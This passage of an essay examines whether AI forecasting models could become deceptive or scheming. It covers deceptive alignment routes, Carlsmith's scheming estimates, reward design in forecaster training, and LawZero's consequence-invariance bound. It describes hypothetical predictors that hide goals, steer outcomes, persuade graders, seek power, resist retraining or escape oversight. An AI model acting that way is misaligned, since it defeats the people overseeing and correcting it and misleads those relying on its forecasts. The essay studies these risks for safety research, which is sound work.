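The deceptive agent forecasts well in training only because doing so serves its other goal. This is called deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues consider two ways training might produce such an agent.

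On the first, the result depends heavily on what the model learns early, a property known as high path dependence. Early in training, the model picks up a rough goal that goes along with accuracy, such as agreeing with the market price. Its understanding of the world then improves faster than training corrects the goal. Eventually it understands how its developers are training it and forecasts well so that they won't change its goal, which means its forecasts no longer reveal that the goal is wrong.

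If path dependence is low, training produces much the same kind of system whatever the order of learning, and a general bias towards simplicity determines which kind. A deceptive agent can have a very simple long-term goal and work out what its developers want only when it needs to. If the intended goal is complicated, not having to encode it makes the agent much simpler.

Both routes therefore need an intended goal that is hard to learn or describe, such as "satisfy human preferences". Prediction is not that kind of goal, because nearly all the difficulty of predicting lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive agent also has to do. Once a system has a good world model, the goal "report what this model implies" takes very little extra to specify.

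To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it. If a simple long-term goal takes 20 bits and human preferences take 200, training is 2^180 times as likely to find the simple goal. If prediction takes 22 bits, training is only 4 times as likely to find the simple goal as prediction, and other biases could easily reverse that advantage.

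Hubinger and colleagues add that training a model to predict text does little to encourage two things a deceptive agent needs: situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and how it fits into the world, and goals that extend beyond the present prediction. They still expect situational awareness to develop eventually, because it helps a little with prediction.

### The cost of specifying a camera

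Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor also needs a rule for what counts as the thing it is predicting. For a share price, the rule has to cover days when the exchange is closed, the data feed is wrong or somebody has tampered with the record. Many rules give the same results on all the training data but different results in such cases.

The simplest solution is probably the general inductor, which considers every possible source of its data. But those sources include simulations, so the inductor may end up as a predictor that models its world as a simulation run by its operators. To avoid that, a plain predictor needs some built-in information about physical data sources, which makes it more complex. A deceptive agent doesn't need this information, because whenever the rule is unclear, it can work out which answer would bring it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues worry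 that "do whatever gets you the most power" may be a very compact substitute for a sensible-looking rule.

The deceptive agent, however, also needs a rule for judging how well its own goal is going in any situation. An agent that wants a market crash, for example, has to settle whether the exchange closing for good counts as one. So the comparison is between the complexity of this rule and that of the plain predictor's rule for how the state of the world determines the data it sees, and nobody knows which is simpler. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers can make a plain predictor more likely by collecting their data in as simple a way as possible.

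Forecasting systems look good by this standard, because one price from one source that the operators name in advance is much easier to specify than "the text people put on the internet, after filtering". Withholding forecasts adds a complication, since the operators want the price as it would be if nobody had read the forecast. But a predictor that never represents its own forecast as an event in the world needs no extra mechanism to meet this requirement.

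### Reporting a belief or maximising a score

Suppose a predictor has estimated that an event has probability q. A plain reporter outputs q, while a score maximiser works out the expected score of each possible forecast and outputs the best one. If the forecast can't affect the event, the best one is always q, because the score is proper. The search then takes extra computation only to return q, so any pressure towards simpler or faster computation should remove it.

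There is good reason to think that withholding forecasts affects the predictor's inner goal as well as the outer objective. Searching through possible forecasts improves the predictor's score only when forecasts are released and can affect the outcome, because the search could then find one that scores better than the honest forecast.

But the argument assumes that training rewards honesty, and a small technical choice can make that assumption false. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on Polymarket questions, with the negative Brier score as its reward. One of the methods it tested, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus that average, by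 the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the answers all lie close to p. If the event happens, the differences in reward are proportional to 1 − p. So is their spread, and dividing one by the other cancels it. The upward push is then equally strong whether the model said 20 percent or 90. If the event doesn't happen, the downward push is equally strong too. For an event with probability q, the average push is proportional to

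q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which doesn't depend on the forecast at all. If the true chance is 70 percent, training pushes the forecast up until it reaches 100. Without the division, the average push is proportional to q − p and stops at 70.

Turtel and colleagues saw this sort of overconfidence. With the division, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the figure was 7.9 percent. The forecasts did not affect the labels in either case, but with the division, a model that exaggerated its beliefs would have done better than one that reported them, so a model would have benefited from an extra step between belief and forecast.

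### Does generality lead to consequentialism?

Even a predictor that reports its beliefs has to choose which evidence to attend to, which calculations to run and when to stop. Some alignment researchers think that this will turn a sufficiently general predictor into a consequentialist, a system that pursues its objective by whatever means are available. In their view, training has already shaped thousands of these small internal choices to serve accuracy, so if the predictor later becomes able to hack its own hardware or manipulate its readers, it would naturally use those abilities for accuracy as well. A capable enough system could work out how to influence its data at the first attempt, so training it only on forecasts that nobody read would offer little protection.

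Critics reply that this overlooks how such a system would develop. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps. Before it produced a consequentialist that always identified when it had to forecast accurately, it would have to produce one that sometimes got this wrong. That earlier version would distort a forecast during training and score badly, and the next update would weaken whatever caused the distortion. It is also unclear why training would favour this design in particular. Nobody expects training to produce a predictor that forecasts well until deployment and then only displays a picture of a paperclip, yet that predictor would fit the labels equally well.

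The reply is that an early consequentialist might make no such mistakes. It would forecast honestly while it was too weak to see any alternative, and by the time it saw one, it would be clever enough to hide its goals. Training would then neither favour nor remove it.

This is possible, but the predictor would have to go from never considering influence to concealing it competently, with almost no intermediate stages. Random withholding makes that harder, except for a predictor that steers only on rare, very valuable questions.

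### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebut six arguments that a system trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. One of them, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, closely resembles the argument from generality. According to this argument, good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, something goal-directed has to make those decisions, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity.

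Cohen and Hutter answer that this attention-directing part should come to believe that its choices affect only the computation now running, which ends when the prediction comes out. To make choices, the part needs a model of their effects, and this is the simplest one. In a more elaborate model, the choices also change the state of a computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, but the elaborate one needs an extra piece to connect the choices to the physical world, so Cohen and Hutter expect the part to settle on the simpler one. The system may then know a great deal about Earth without treating its own choices as events there.

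This answer concerns imitation, but it also applies to forecasting, and it works best with labels the forecasts cannot affect. If a forecast can change its own label, the simple model gets some scores wrong, and a predictor that accounts for how readers will react has an advantage. If operators withhold every forecast they train on, the simple model remains good enough for each question considered separately.

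Cohen and Hutter also think gradient descent would gradually remove a deceptive agent. Such an agent needs one part that works out the honest answer and another that decides whether to give it. During training, the second part must always decide to give it, so a fixed connection could replace that part and free its parameters to improve accuracy. The second part can't protect itself by withholding the honest answer, because giving a worse one would also change its parameters.

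Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. The argument is simplest when the two parts use separate parameters. Forecasters that write out their reasoning run the same network again for every word, so the same parameters are used for many purposes. They think training would still gradually erode an unnecessary second use, but the argument is weaker for these forecasters.

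Another of the six arguments is that a system that predicts people must be able to predict their planning, so it must contain some ability to plan, which training could repurpose. Hubinger and colleagues share this worry. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine can work out which emails would get a computer built, but this doesn't send the emails. Something would have to connect the plan to the system's actions, and training a system to imitate people does not favour building that connection for the routine's own plans.

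Their most basic argument doesn't apply to forecasters. It is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. Forecasters aren't meant to imitate humans, and a forecast that starts a bank run can be an ordinary number. Even for imitators, the argument has a gap, because no data show what people would do if they were offered total control.

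### Which goals would lead to scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, assumes that training has produced a goal-directed system and asks whether it would be a schemer. He says that this assumption isn't innocuous. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and has trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. The estimate doesn't cover systems trained only to predict, for which goal-directedness is itself in dispute.

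A schemer needs situational awareness, a goal that extends beyond the current episode, and a belief that doing well in training will help it gain power. If a system has all three, the content of its goal hardly matters, because a system that wants paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time has the same reason to do well in training. The goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. For a forecaster, they would be accuracy, something that closely tracks accuracy, or the score itself.

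Carlsmith takes seriously the counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are many more ways to be one. But he doesn't accept it as it stands, because it ignores how strongly training selects. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the options, 100 extra steps would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have a million steps. Counting may also be the wrong way to predict a choice between types. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it.

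Training may favour a schemer because its goal can be simpler, but a schemer also has to reason about how to pursue that goal and look for chances to act on it. Carlsmith guesses that this extra work outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal. Any capable system already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, so a schemer can be simpler only in the part that selects one of them as its goal. In forecasting, a schemer has to compute the same honest probability as a plain predictor and then do more work.

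Carlsmith also asks how a system would acquire a long-term goal. The goal might arise by chance early in training, although training penalises it whenever it reduces reward. Or training might turn a system into a schemer because schemers score better, which would require a series of small changes that each improve the score. This second route seems ruled out for a predictor that already reports its best estimates, since scheming can't improve on them, but it remains possible for one that is still pursuing a poor proxy for accuracy.

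Carlsmith expects training on shorter tasks to reduce the risk, and a single forecast is about as short as a task can be. Together, these arguments suggest that training on prediction alone is more likely to produce a plain predictor than a goal-directed one. They don't show how rare the dangerous kinds are, which the formal argument about consequence-invariant training addresses. They also don't account for what a model learned before it was trained to forecast.

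### How developers train forecasters now

Few of today's forecasting systems learn from prediction alone. The forecasting company Mantic describes a typical one in a March 2026 post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic started with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose language model that could already reason and follow instructions. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", all about events between August 2024 and December 2025. Mantic already had the answers, but they weren't in the model's earlier training data, which ended before August 2024.

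Other AI agents researched each question in advance. The model read their summary, reasoned in writing and described several scenarios for when the event might occur. Software then calculated a probability from those scenarios. The model made eight attempts at each question and received a reward based on the Brier score. Its test score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That put it slightly ahead of the leading general models in the comparison.

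Other developers follow the same pattern with different questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which already wrote out its reasoning, to give an answer and a probability that it was right. The reward is a version of the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so giving an honest probability still earns the highest expected reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also describes training that rewards a model based only on how events turned out.

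In these systems, the model's predictions do not affect the labels, but those labels are used only in the last stage of training. Turtel and colleagues began with a model already trained on 800,000 examples of another model's reasoning. If earlier stages gave a model some goal, training on 10,000 forecasting questions might remove the goal, leave it unchanged or teach the model when to ignore it. Experiments can measure whether current models already seek reward.

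Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They discuss the hopeful hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a predictive model predictive and only changes which situation it assumes. On this view, a model rewarded for being helpful is predicting what a helpful assistant would write. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Training might instead keep the predicted assistant's planning, discard the rest of the prediction and connect the planning directly to the output, the connection Cohen and Hutter thought was missing.

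If training is strongly path dependent, a model that begins as a plain predictor is more likely to stay one. But if a forecaster is built on a model that has already been through other reinforcement learning, path dependence would also tend to preserve whatever that training instilled. Developers who want the benefit would have to start from a model trained only to predict, and most current forecasters are not built from such models.

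Developers often try to keep a model close to its starting point with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs diverge from those of a reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents kept close to a purely predictive base model in this way. It shows that the penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. The penalty was weaker still in the GRPO training that Turtel and colleagues describe, because they kept resetting the reference to the current model. This limited how fast the model could change, but not how far it could move from its starting point.

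Some forecasting models aren't trained on outcomes. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model called DeepForecaster on grades from another language model. The grader, which is not given the outcome, scores how well the forecaster searched, weighed evidence, reasoned, justified its probabilities and kept its notes, and gives −1 for serious faults such as made-up facts. Chai and colleagues chose this method because outcomes arrive slowly and are a noisy guide to quality. They checked 150 forecasting attempts by leading models and found that attempts with faulty reasoning were right about as often as the rest.

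The method works well. On 126 Polymarket questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better), compared with 0.205 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for human forecasters. But it loses the protection of labels that the forecaster cannot affect. The forecaster cannot improve its reward by changing events, but its own words determine its grade. Honest probabilities earn the best grade only if the grader can recognise them. Otherwise, training rewards the forecaster for persuading the grader, and learning to persuade a language model may also make it better at persuading investors.

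## The argument from consequence-invariant training

Prediction training may favour plain predictors, but operators also need to know how often it produces a dangerous one. In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safe AI, released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In it, Bengio and fifteen co-authors prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, and argue that this bound is very small.

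Bengio and colleagues introduced their Scientist AI design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It is modeled on a theoretical scientist, who explains observations and never acts on the world. In 2025, they argued against hidden goals partly because goals take space to describe. A Scientist AI halves a theory's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less likely. They also argued that planning a takeover would use computing power that the system needs for its predictions, but admitted that this threat needed more research.

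Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI* that the difficulty lies in what happens during training. The network starts with random parameters and no coherent goals, and the ideal predictor that training aims for has none either. But the network could still pick up a goal in between, and the bound is meant to cover every step of training.

### A fixed dataset and one right answer

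LawZero's developers would collect all the data before training starts, and nothing the new predictor does during training would add to it. They would label each record as a fact or a claim. They could record "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, but they would record a flat-Earth society's theory as "the society's FAQ stated this in 2025", which is true whether or not the theory is. The predictor then has to explain why somebody wrote it, and must always consider the explanation that the theory is correct. Bengio's team hope that a predictor trained this way can learn from human writing without absorbing the writers' goals.

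For every question, the predictor should answer with the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs, P₀, once one takes account of the dataset, Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement and x is its context. The training loss, J, is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question. "Honest" in this argument means matching the posterior, which can itself be wrong if the data are poor.

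The training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no update or choice between checkpoints may depend on what deploying a predictor would cause. Fixing the data goes further than withholding forecasts at random, because a system that keeps learning from withheld forecasts will meet questions shaped by the forecasts it released earlier. A fixed dataset avoids this, at least until the next training run.

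Forecasts that change their own outcomes are handled separately. The predictor learns to estimate, for example, how likely a bank run would be if a 90 percent chance were announced. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, then looks for an announcement that would turn out to be accurate. In the earlier example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, the code would find the fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, and could announce 10 because it is the safest. The predictor therefore does not choose the fixed point. However, the code relies on correct estimates for announcements that nobody makes, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting those estimates right as an open problem.

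The last component is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the same predictor estimates how likely some specified harm is if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a set amount. For example, a limit of 0.5 would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 percent to 2 percent, because the log-odds go up by about 0.70. A predictor that aimed to cause the harm would therefore also have to understate the danger to get its answer released.

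### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

"No update may depend on the consequences" is a rule about computer code. Bengio's team also gave a mathematical definition using symmetries.

A possible world is one way the world could go. A shuffle, written σ, matches each possible world with another one. Matched worlds must share the same past, and the shuffle must leave the prior probability of every event unchanged. One simple shuffle swaps heads and tails in every world for a fair coin toss that hasn't happened yet, along with everything that follows from the toss.

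A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such shuffle:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Suppose a bank will survive if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. The shuffle swaps survival and failure, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to give each a probability of 50 percent. A predictor that gave 60 percent because it preferred failure would not be consequence-invariant.

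The posterior always passes this test. The data lie in the past, so a shuffle leaves them alone, and it doesn't change any prior probability. Therefore

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, Dₙ) / P₀(σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

A predictor that answers 50 percent to everything also passes, so the test does not measure accuracy. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail it, because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio's team therefore apply the requirement to the training process. Training is consequence-invariant if the chance of an update from one predictor to another stays the same when both are shuffled.

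This makes training even-handed, but it doesn't stop training from producing a predictor that wants a particular outcome. If a boom really were the mirror image of a crash, and the random starting networks were even-handed too, training would be just as likely to produce a predictor that wants a boom as one that wants a crash. It could still produce one of them, just as a pencil balanced on its tip falls even though it has no preferred direction.

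Even-handedness helps against very specific goals. If a million mirror-image goals were equally likely to arise by accident, each would have at most a one in a million chance. But it helps much less against outcomes that serve many goals. Bengio's team itself cites arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are useful for almost any goal, so a predictor might resist retraining whichever of the million goals it had picked up.

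### A random walk that believes its forecasts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes a small example that shows exactly which kinds of steering the symmetry rules out. A point moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability that the point will move right. Any forecast between 25 and 75 percent becomes the actual probability, so if the predictor says 70 percent, the point moves right with probability 70 percent. More extreme forecasts have the same effect as the nearest limit.

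Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone would let the predictor steer the point wherever it liked. But the example has a mirror symmetry. If one swaps left and right at every future step, and reverses the forecasts to match, the prior probabilities don't change. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the point's current position. Write b(z) for the predictor's bias, meaning its forecast of a step to the right minus one half. The equation then becomes

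b(−z) = −b(z).

Mathematicians call a function like this odd. The bias must be zero at position 0, and any push to the right at position 1 requires an equal push to the left at position −1.

Suppose the predictor steers the point toward 3. It has to push right from everywhere below 3, including both 1 and −1, so its bias isn't odd, and the symmetry rules out that bias. The symmetry still allows other kinds of steering.

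| What the predictor steers towards | Bias at −4 | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 | At 4 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | No |
| 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Yes |
| 3 or −3, whichever is nearer | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Yes |

Bengio's team point out that a pull towards zero survives. The last row, which follows from the same equation, is more worrying. It describes steering that enlarges whatever lead one side already has. A predictor would push every event towards its likelier outcome to make the world easier to forecast, and the symmetry would not prevent this, because it treats both sides alike. If anything prevents such steering, it is that training does not reward it.

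More symmetries give more protection. In a second version of the example, the positions form a circle and the point starts at a random one. Rotating the circle is then also a symmetry, so the predictor has to give the same forecast at every position and can't aim for any of them. It is unclear how many such symmetries the real world has. A bank's failure and its survival are not symmetric outcomes, and where the past already settles an event, no symmetry can change it. Bengio's team call this dependence on the number of usable symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

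### The bound

The main theorem concerns a harmful event H that the developers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is defined as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. If the background chance of H is 0.1 percent and the limit is 0.69, a predictor is dangerous if it raises the chance above about 0.2 percent. The definition uses probabilities from the posterior because nobody knows the true ones.

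The next step is to sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that the predictors in each band are about equally close to the posterior.

In each band, some fraction of the random networks that training starts from is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions.

C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. The bound must hold for every band at every step.

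The bound is the product of the two:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. At any step of training, the trained predictor falls into some band. The chance that a predictor in that band is dangerous was at most R_shell at the start, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad, so it is now at most R_shell × C_bad. This bound holds for every band, so it holds for the average over all of them. For example, if one network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band at the start, and training never multiplies the fraction by more than a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

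Because of the bands, C_bad measures only whether training favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. Without them, it might also have to include the overall increase in accurate predictors, which are extremely rare among random networks but become common with training.

To show why R_shell might be small, Bengio's team imagine a predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users, through gradual influence over 100 critical turns of conversation with each. The guardrail has to approve every one of these turns, so the predictor must make 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

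0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The fraction is so small that training could multiply it by a trillion and it would still be negligible.

### Whether training could make rare predictors common

The theorem assumes a limit on C_bad rather than deriving one, and its proof does not use consequence-invariance. The role of consequence-invariance is to make a small C_bad plausible, since a training process that never responds to predictors' consequences does not directly favour predictors with harmful ones. Bengio's team accept that training could still favour such predictors by accident, if danger correlates with something the training process does respond to, such as the size of the gradients.

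Anyone who expects training to produce hidden goals will dispute this assumption. They think training selects for accuracy, not harm, and that pursuing goals may be an easy way for a system to become accurate. In that case, the link between danger and what training selects for would not be accidental, and C_bad could be huge. It wouldn't help much that dangerous systems are rare at the start, because a starting fraction of 10^−20,000 can still grow by a factor of up to 10^20,000.

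A Go example in Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) can support either side. Perhaps one move in a hundred is good, and a player makes about a hundred moves, so someone moving at random has a 10^−200 chance of playing well throughout. Bengio takes this to show how small a share of all predictors could successfully pursue a difficult goal. Yet AI systems play Go at a superhuman level, because their training included a signal about who won each game. LawZero's training differs in that it would contain no such signal about harm. The two sides disagree about whether the accuracy signal could still produce a predictor that successfully pursues a harmful goal.

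The two numbers in the bound correspond quite closely to the two routes to deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described. R_shell concerns which kinds of system are common among equally accurate random networks, and it is nearly all that matters if training has low path dependence. C_bad concerns what the route through training adds, which matters when path dependence is high. The bound therefore has a precise term for each worry, but it doesn't show that either number is small.

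The illustration with 10,000 errors is also less reassuring than it looks, because it treats the errors as independent when one flaw could cause them all. A predictor that had learned to classify flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 turns of conversation, and so might a predictor with a goal that the harm would serve. The probability of the errors would then depend on how rare the flaw is, however many errors it causes. By the 2025 paper's way of counting, a goal that takes 20 extra bits to describe would have odds of about one in a million. That is vastly more likely than 10^−20,000, and a million-fold increase during training would cancel out the goal's initial improbability.

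Bengio's team say clearly that the 1 percent figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In an appendix, they replace the simple product with a more detailed estimate for each band:

dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how unusual a dangerous pattern of errors is. Their product, dΨ, makes the fraction small. The other terms make it larger: N counts the different patterns that would cause the harm, K_μ allows for an uneven choice of starting networks, and K is the contribution of training. The hope is that K depends only on the number of errors the harm requires, which should be far smaller than d. According to the appendix, however, dΨ can shrink sharply if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

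The team also respond to the concern that a predictor could have hidden goals. A Scientist AI writes out the explanations behind its predictions, and the predictor assigns a probability to each statement in them. A hidden optimiser would either show up in these explanations or have to keep making errors that the training loss penalises. This should catch a crude schemer, but the team admit that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

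A simpler fallback argument is that, with enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the deployed system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This argument doesn't need C_bad. But it holds only in the limit, and developers always stop training before they reach it. It also relies on the predictor being accurate on nearly all questions, rather than all of them. At any finite stage, the predictor could still be badly wrong on a few, and a predictor with a goal would have an incentive to choose which ones.

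### Many errors or one

How useful the bound is depends mainly on how many errors a harm requires. The figures below assume the same illustrative 1 percent chance for each independent error.

| Errors the harm requires | Fraction of predictors that make them all | Increase during training that makes the bound useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion times |
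| 10,000 | 1 in 10^20,000 | 10^20,000 times |

In the bank run example, the newspaper's code compares the three accurate announcements and chooses the one the predictor rates safest. If the predictor underestimates the danger of announcing 90 percent, the code may announce it, and depositors will rush to withdraw their money. That single error can cause the run even though the forecast of 90 percent comes true.

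Where there is no convenient fixed point, the predictor would perhaps need to make two errors, a distorted forecast and an underestimate of the harm it would do. Either way, the harm is very far from the last row of the table.

Bengio's team therefore limit their claim to harms that need either many errors or very large ones, and they exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The exclusion makes sense, because no training method can prevent every mistake. But a single well-chosen distortion by a predictor with a goal looks just like an honest mistake, and the theorem gives no way to tell them apart.

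Real networks can be accurate on almost every question and confidently wrong on a few unusual ones, and Bengio's team accept that any predictor with finite training may have such questions. The simplest version of the appendix's calculation instead treats errors as random noise spread over all the questions. If the typical error is 1 percentage point, an error of 80 points is then 80 standard deviations out and practically never happens. Training must give safety questions a reasonable share of the total weight, but any single one may still count for very little. Random withholding has the same weakness, which lets rare deviations get past it.

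The argument therefore works best against the kind of catastrophe LawZero worries about most. A system that outputs only probabilities would probably need a long campaign to escape oversight or to concentrate economic power in one company. It would have to mislead many people about many things, and each false answer would give the guardrail or the operators another chance to detect the problem. The argument is much weaker against a predictor that seeks to cause one crash on one day. The bound should be fairly persuasive to someone who thinks AI disasters come from sustained campaigns and accepts the assumption about C_bad, but not to someone who worries about a few decisive moments.

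Even if the predictor is perfectly honest, the guardrail has a related problem. It checks one answer at a time, so many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 released answers raises the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01, and the effects simply add, the total is almost 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio's team acknowledge this and suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among the answers, but they leave the details for later work.

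### When later datasets include the predictor's own effects

A predictor trained on data up to 2026 will be out of date by 2028, and its developers will want to train a new one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows them to add events from the intervening years, including those that the first predictor's forecasts helped cause.

Suppose the first predictor announced a 90 percent chance of a bank run, and the run followed. The second predictor then trains on a record of that run. Its forecast had no influence on the label, and training does not reward it for what the first predictor did. If the record includes the announcement, the second predictor can correctly learn that announcing 90 percent leads to a run. If the announcement is missing, the run suggests instead that banks of this kind are fragile. The second predictor might then give a high forecast for a similar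 bank and so help to cause another run, without having any goal.

Bengio's team would rightly treat the announcement as an outside intervention and not as a symptom of the bank's condition. But this works only if the developers know which forecasts people acted on. That may be feasible for a newspaper's own predictor, but it would be much harder for share prices, where hundreds of firms use forecasts they don't publish.

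A predictor might also try to shape its successors' data. The team replies that the current training run doesn't reward this, because it uses only the fixed dataset. That is correct, and it removes one reason for a predictor to learn such behaviour, but it doesn't affect a predictor that already seeks to influence its successors for some other reason. Such a predictor would be one of the dangerous ones that the bound has to show are rare, so the reply again depends on C_bad.

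Selection could also return between training runs if a company keeps the training recipes whose predictors do best in use. No single run would break the rule, so the ban would also have to cover the company's research programme, which would be much harder to audit than its training code.

A fixed historical dataset contains no live questions, so training on it gives up the test that random withholding provides. Bengio's team suggest adding small artificial cases in which a forecast does affect its outcome, so that the predictor can learn from them. Operators could also combine the two methods by withholding some of the finished predictor's forecasts only to check its accuracy.

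### Criticism and possible tests

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the result, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time, which leaves out the rival and similar models that caused serious problems for counterfactual oracles. It assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the posterior.

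Some of the published criticism concerns the earlier proposal and doesn't bear on the 2026 bound, which concerns only the predictor's own goals. In the forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, the writer objects that an honest answer to "how can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent, and that people would then build it. The writer also doubts that a system can learn cause and effect without running experiments. Both are reasonable doubts about how useful or safe the whole project would be. A commenter replied to the second that one can often work out causes from simple assumptions, such as that a cause comes before its effect.

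The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, reports two more practical doubts: the approach may be less solid in practice than on paper, and it may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while training a frontier system would cost billions. In the full interview, Bengio said that nobody can guarantee that AI companies' current methods will fail, but that even a 1 percent chance of disaster is too high.

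Researchers could test parts of the argument now. They could train many small predictors from different random starts, sort them by loss, and search each narrow band of loss for dangerous ones. If they found many, R_shell or C_bad would have to be large. They could also check whether anything visible during training, such as the gradients, predicts which networks turn out dangerous. A strong signal would count against the assumption about C_bad. Finding no dangerous networks would be weaker evidence, because a fraction like one in a million is far too small to measure by training a few hundred networks. Measuring R_shell for very accurate predictors is harder still, because nobody will ever find one by picking networks at random.

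LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing language models to behave more like a Scientist AI. Fine-tuning takes less compute and is closer to how companies build forecasters today, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, because R_shell describes networks with random parameters, and earlier training may already have given a language model goals.

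## What experiments on trained models show

LawZero's bound doesn't cover forecasters built on existing language models. Experiments do at least show that a system can quite easily learn something its developers never rewarded, even when every reward and label in training is correct. But nearly all these experiments tested game-playing agents, chatbots or coding models, and no published experiment seems to compare a predictor trained on withheld forecasts with one trained on released forecasts.

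### Wrong goals from correct rewards

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

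This is goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin on every training level, so training couldn't favour either goal. Training on settled questions likewise can't favour an honest predictor over one whose goal is a crash.

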